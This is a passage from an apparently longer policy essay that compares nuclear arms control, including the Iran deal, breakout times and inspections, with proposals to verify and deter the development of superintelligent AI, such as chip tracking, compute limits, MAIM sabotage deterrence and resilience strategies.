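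The Iran nuclear deal also sped up detection and decision-making. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants daily, and Iran could delay their access to a suspected secret site elsewhere for no more than 24 days. Any of the major powers in the deal could restore United Nations sanctions in about 65 days through a procedure called snapback, which no veto could stop. Together these steps took 89 days, leaving about nine months of a one-year breakout time for sanctions or force to work. With a breakout time of two or three months, the same procedures could have been too slow.

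Snapback mattered because governments had been slow to respond to earlier warnings. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose its first sanctions over the programme until December 2006, 52 months later. Governments also had nearly four years' warning of North Korea's first test, which was enough time to respond.

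Governments would probably be slow to interpret a warning about AI as well. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises to practice that step, in which players advise the American government during a security crisis that is also an early sign of transformative AI.

The United States left the Iran deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days, and by 2025 American intelligence thought it would probably take less than a week. Iran had restricted the inspectors since 2021, but they could still see its stock of enriched uranium growing. The inspectors had detected the breach, but any diplomatic procedure would have taken longer than a week, so only force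 that a government had prepared in advance could have stopped Iran in time.

### What force achieved in Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. The attacks wrecked or disabled most of Iran's known enrichment capacity and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years.

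Both estimates leave out what inspectors could no longer see. The IAEA estimated that just before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. In November the agency said it could no longer account for the uranium. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used snapback, which restored the sanctions in a month as designed, and Iran abandoned an agreement to resume inspections.

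The strikes therefore probably lengthened Iran's breakout time from days to months, but they also added an unknown amount to the time needed to detect a new effort. A small hidden plant would be enough to finish enriching the uranium, and nobody could look for one on the ground.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, eight months after an attack that was supposed to set Iran back by up to two years. An attacker that only delays its rival must decide again whether to attack, as in the bargaining example based on Fearon. The second war did far wider damage, but bombing can't reveal where the uranium is, and Iranian politicians have since debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

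Force has a mixed record elsewhere. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War ten years later.

### When inspection helps an attacker

A government with nothing illegal to hide may still refuse inspectors, because what they learn could help an enemy attack it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. They find this problem in three arms races, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

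Whether inspections can meet both requirements may depend on the size of a state's arsenal. Suppose a state gains 60 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if caught. It would then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of being caught were above 60 per cent. Suppose also that inspections with a 60 per cent chance of catching cheating show the rival where 60 per cent of the state's permitted missiles are, and that the two percentages stay equal as inspections improve. A state with a large arsenal might still feel safe if its rival could find 80 per cent of its missiles, so it could accept inspections anywhere between 60 and 80 per cent. A state with few missiles might need to hide half of them, so it could not safely accept inspections good enough to deter cheating.

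Iraq was in the second position after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing the inspectors, partly because it feared they would expose the people and places that kept him in power. It had some reason to fear this, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and in December 1998 American and British forces attacked the headquarters of the organisations that protected him.

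Sometimes negotiators can find a way to verify compliance that reveals little else. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk and examined what came out. They could confirm that no banned missiles were leaving, but they didn't learn where the army would deploy the permitted ones.

### When a coming shift makes attack rational

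In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask when it makes sense to attack a rival to stop it from becoming stronger. The first requirement is that the rival's new power would harm the attacker more than a war would. American advocates of attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s had trouble meeting this requirement, since the planned bombing would not have won the war.

A state has no reason to start a weapons programme if it knows that its rivals will see the programme and attack. Debs and Monteiro therefore conclude that large shifts in military power lead to war only when others can't observe the investment behind them. A state that can build in secret is tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and rivals who fear this may attack a state that is building nothing.

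Suppose a rival's weapon would do a government 80 units of harm, and a preventive war would do it 30 units of harm and certainly succeed. The government should attack if it thinks the chance that the rival is building the weapon is above 37.5 per cent. If the war would work only half the time, the government should wait until it is 75 per cent sure. If sabotage could stop the weapon with only 5 units of harm to the government, a chance of just over 6 per cent would be enough to justify it.

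Mistaken attacks are therefore more likely when attacking is easy and effective. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion about preventive wars in their model. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where troops found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Iran is a less clear example because it did have enriched uranium, but American intelligence had told Congress in March 2025 that the country was not building a bomb.

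Together, the two theories imply that only a fairly narrow range of transparency is safe. Rivals have to see enough of each other's programmes to avoid attacking out of suspicion, but not so much that an attack would succeed.

### What inspectors could check in AI

An AI agreement would probably start by tracking chips, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and could record where each one goes. Data centres are also hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment. Large training runs are much harder to check, because the same chips in the same building can train a forbidden model one week and serve ordinary customers the next.

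*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, examines ways to check what chips are doing without exposing company secrets. Some would use security features built into the chips, while others would use separate devices that monitor a data centre's power use or the traffic between its machines. Interviews and protected whistleblowers can also provide information. Much of this equipment still needs to be developed and tested against the determined attempts states would make to fool it.

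The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one such method in 2023. Chips would regularly save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would pick records at random and repeat that part of the training to see whether it matched what the owner had declared. If forbidden work made up 1 per cent of the records, and inspectors could recognise it whenever they picked it, 20 checks would have an 18 per cent chance of finding it and 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance. The method would reveal nothing about chips the inspectors didn't know existed.

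#### Can anyone tell a dangerous project from a business?

Experts disagree about whether AI suits this kind of inspection. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses run through the whole economy and often look identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman, however, think a project to build ASI would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that verification has worked before under these conditions.

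The second view fits a secret government project better than it fits the present industry. The companies closest to ASI, if anyone is close, train their most capable models to sell them. An inspector could see that a company was training a very large model, but would find it harder to tell whether the model was a product or a bid for dominance.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep their access to rich markets. This could help verify promises about weapons, such as the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, but it would do little about ASI, which would be dangerous whether it was labeled military or civilian.

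#### A draft agreement and its breakout time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of ASI, published a draft international agreement in 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, whatever their purpose, and inspectors would monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings ASI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

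Some arithmetic shows why such limits have to be strict. In training, an H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 would take 29 days to do 10^26 operations, about what a very large training run took in 2025. That would be the breakout time to a model of that size for a government that took over such a cluster from its inspectors. A hidden group of 750 chips would need more than ten years to do the same, and 16 chips would need about five years just to reach the draft's limit of 10^24.

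Inspectors could easily detect a breach at a registered data centre, but governments would face a very hard decision because they would have only weeks to act. They would have years to act against a hidden cluster, if anyone found it. An agreement could give governments more time to respond to a breach at a registered site by spreading the chips over several countries or removing the fast connections that let them work as one machine.

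### Why limits on computing power wear out

These breakout times shrink as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency triples every year, the same capability needs a ninth of the computation after two years. The 100,000-chip cluster would then need three days instead of 29, and the hidden group of 750 chips would need 14 months instead of ten years.

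Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is close to a threefold reduction each year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a fourfold reduction each year. MIRI's Aaron Scher later made an informal estimate of up to 60-fold a year for reaching a level that some model has already reached.

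| Efficiency gain per year | Computation needed after two years | Time until 10^24 operations do the work of today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (low end of Ho and colleagues) | About a third | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | A ninth | 4.2 years |
| 5.3 times (high end of Ho and colleagues) | 1/28 | 2.8 years |
| 60 times (Scher) | 1/3,600 | 1.1 years |

Scher's figure is so much higher partly because he measured the rate for catching up, and a developer catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and its models' answers. A violator trying to go beyond every existing model has nobody to copy, so the lower rates may be a better guide to how fast it could move. But if the worry is that a small group will eventually reproduce a model that is already dangerous, Scher's rate is the right one.

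A strict agreement would also slow the erosion by forbidding the large experiments that companies partly rely on to find more efficient methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many past gains were much smaller for small models than for large ones, so a limit that kept models small might last longer than the table suggests. Even so, a fixed limit would gradually stop working. Members would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would ban things that people had been doing legally.

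### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose relying on threats instead. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

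The sabotage could begin covertly, with spies finding out what a rival was doing and insiders or hackers then corrupting its training data or spoiling a training run. If that failed, the next step would be open cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, and after that missile strikes on data centres. Burying the data centres would not protect them, because construction would take years and rivals could attack before it was finished.

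Besides deterrence, the strategy includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI. To make the stand-off more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to announce how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

MAIM is attractive because sabotage can be fast. A government with access to its rival's networks could respond within hours, whereas sanctions take months. But it would have to break into those networks long beforehand, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might see it as preparation for war. The threat also depends on the government detecting the project in time and knowing when it has gone too far.

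#### Seeing the project

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that chips, data centres and other things a government can count probably don't predict a rival's progress by themselves. On the efficiency figures above, a rival's effective capacity would grow ninefold in two years even if its computing power stayed flat. A government that tracked only computing power might conclude that nothing had changed.

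Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system that both sides trust to inspect AI projects and report only whether they have broken the rules. This would get around the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because no foreign official would see the secrets. But nobody has shown that two hostile governments would trust the same inspector. And if the rival has to let the inspector in, MAIM needs much of the cooperation it was supposed to make unnecessary.

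#### Knowing when to act

AI improves a little at a time, unlike an invasion, which crosses a border at a definite moment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts MAIM's description of the strategic situation but calls its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND adds that superintelligence is likely to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack.

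Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that take over AI research and improve themselves without human help. This would be an important threshold, but a company can automate its research gradually, and from outside, 80 per cent automation looks much like 90 per cent. Karl Mueller notes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that clear red lines also show an opponent exactly how far it can safely go.

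#### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford treats MAIM as a prediction about how states will behave and doubts it is right. AI lacks several features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clarity about who attacked and confidence in being able to retaliate.

Even a fairly likely threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing ASI. If the state values dominance at 100 and would lose 50 from being sabotaged, it should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than 67 per cent likely to succeed. If it values dominance at 1,000, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. Anyone who believes that ASI would give its owner control of the world should therefore expect some governments to run very large risks to get it.

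Sabotage also has to stop the project for a long time. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. AI developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to an earlier copy once they discover a problem.

Threats of retaliation may not discourage the saboteur either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might be glad if each side wrecked the other's AI industry, because the leader would lose more. But China might not want to attack at all. It could let American companies do the expensive work, steal the results and concentrate on using them better. In that case, destroying American laboratories would hurt China too.

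#### Starting a war by mistake

Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also fears that a doctrine of striking first would leave both ready to attack at short notice, based on signs from the other's laboratories that nobody can read reliably. In his view, nuclear deterrence was stable during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by attacking first, but MAIM depends on each side being able to do so.

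The quieter forms of sabotage answer part of this objection, since spoiling a training run kills nobody. But Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack may be more tempting because it looks containable. They see only three ways for a state to race to ASI without a serious risk of war: its rivals could fail to realise how important ASI is, the state could keep its project secret, or the rivals could believe they might still win. The third means that a close race may make an attack less likely, though it also encourages developers to cut corners.

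Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible if a leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. A leader that wants to avoid attack therefore has reason to give its rivals some control in advance, such as a share in running the data centres.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. Root likewise found that two rivals in a simple version of the race end up sabotaging each other without anyone planning it. But their reply is weaker against Mazarr, who thinks the attacks are impractical and that neither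 government yet sees the race as a contest for permanent dominance. If he is right, announcing a doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage.

### Keeping the ability to restart

A state can also respond to a breach by resuming its own programme instead of attacking. In the first example, the violator needs 12 months. Suppose the other side notices after three months, takes one more to decide and needs six to finish its own weapon. It will be ready after ten months, two months before the violator, so a state that expects this response has nothing to gain from a breach.

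When two sides are equally close to building a weapon, the one that breaks the agreement gains a lead equal to the time the other takes to detect the breach and decide what to do. Suppose each is six months from having the weapon. One breaks the agreement and finishes in month six. The other notices in month three, decides in month four to build its own, and finishes in month ten, so the violator has the weapon alone for four months. If both had started two years away, the gap would still be four months.

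Inspectors therefore matter more here than the state of the suspended programme. Keeping both programmes two years from success rather than six months still helps, because it gives governments time to try sanctions or persuasion before anyone has the weapon. But a state can't easily keep an AI team ready without letting it do research, and that research brings both sides closer to success and gradually weakens any limit on computing power.

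A false alarm can also start a race if one side restarts in response and the other sees this as a breach and restarts too.

### Resilience in place of prevention

Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy, AGI Rideout, suits the case where nobody can stop the technology. It is inspired by the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it is not meant to slow AI progress.

Resilience gives a government more time to respond. If it can survive its rival getting the technology, it only has to act before the rival turns that technology into usable weapons. If training a model takes one month and building the weapons it designs takes two years, the government has 25 months to act instead of one. As Fearon argued about nuclear deterrents, factories and armies are slow to change even if research is fast. The extra time doesn't help if the danger is that the rival will lose control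 of its AI during training.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar but adds diplomacy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI industries. Both would also gather better intelligence on AI programmes and stay competitive in the technology. Above all, they would make their societies harder to damage, for example by improving cybersecurity and preparing to run essential services when systems fail. Much of this would also help against terrorists and AI accidents, so the money would not be wasted if the other country turned out to be harmless.

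Mueller acknowledges that resilience has drawbacks. A government has to pay for it in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks, and the companies that own most of the industry will resist measures that slow them down. An attacker can look for the weakest point, and if it has almost nothing to lose, it may try even with little chance of success. Mueller recommends better ways of tracing covert attacks, which would make them riskier without threatening anybody.

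Some kinds of resilience would also make an agreement harder to verify. Spare power supplies and backup copies don't interfere with inspections, but Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, and hiding a data centre from attackers also hides it from inspectors. MAIM has the opposite problem, because under it states would leave their data centres exposed to attack. A government that wanted both verification and safety from attack would do better to tell inspectors where all its data centres are and have enough of them that losing a few would not matter.

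Resilience and the ability to restart work better together than separately. In the example with equally ready rivals, a violator had the technology to itself for four months. That would be frightening for a country whose power grid and deterrent might not last a week against the technology, but much less so for one that could hold out for a year.
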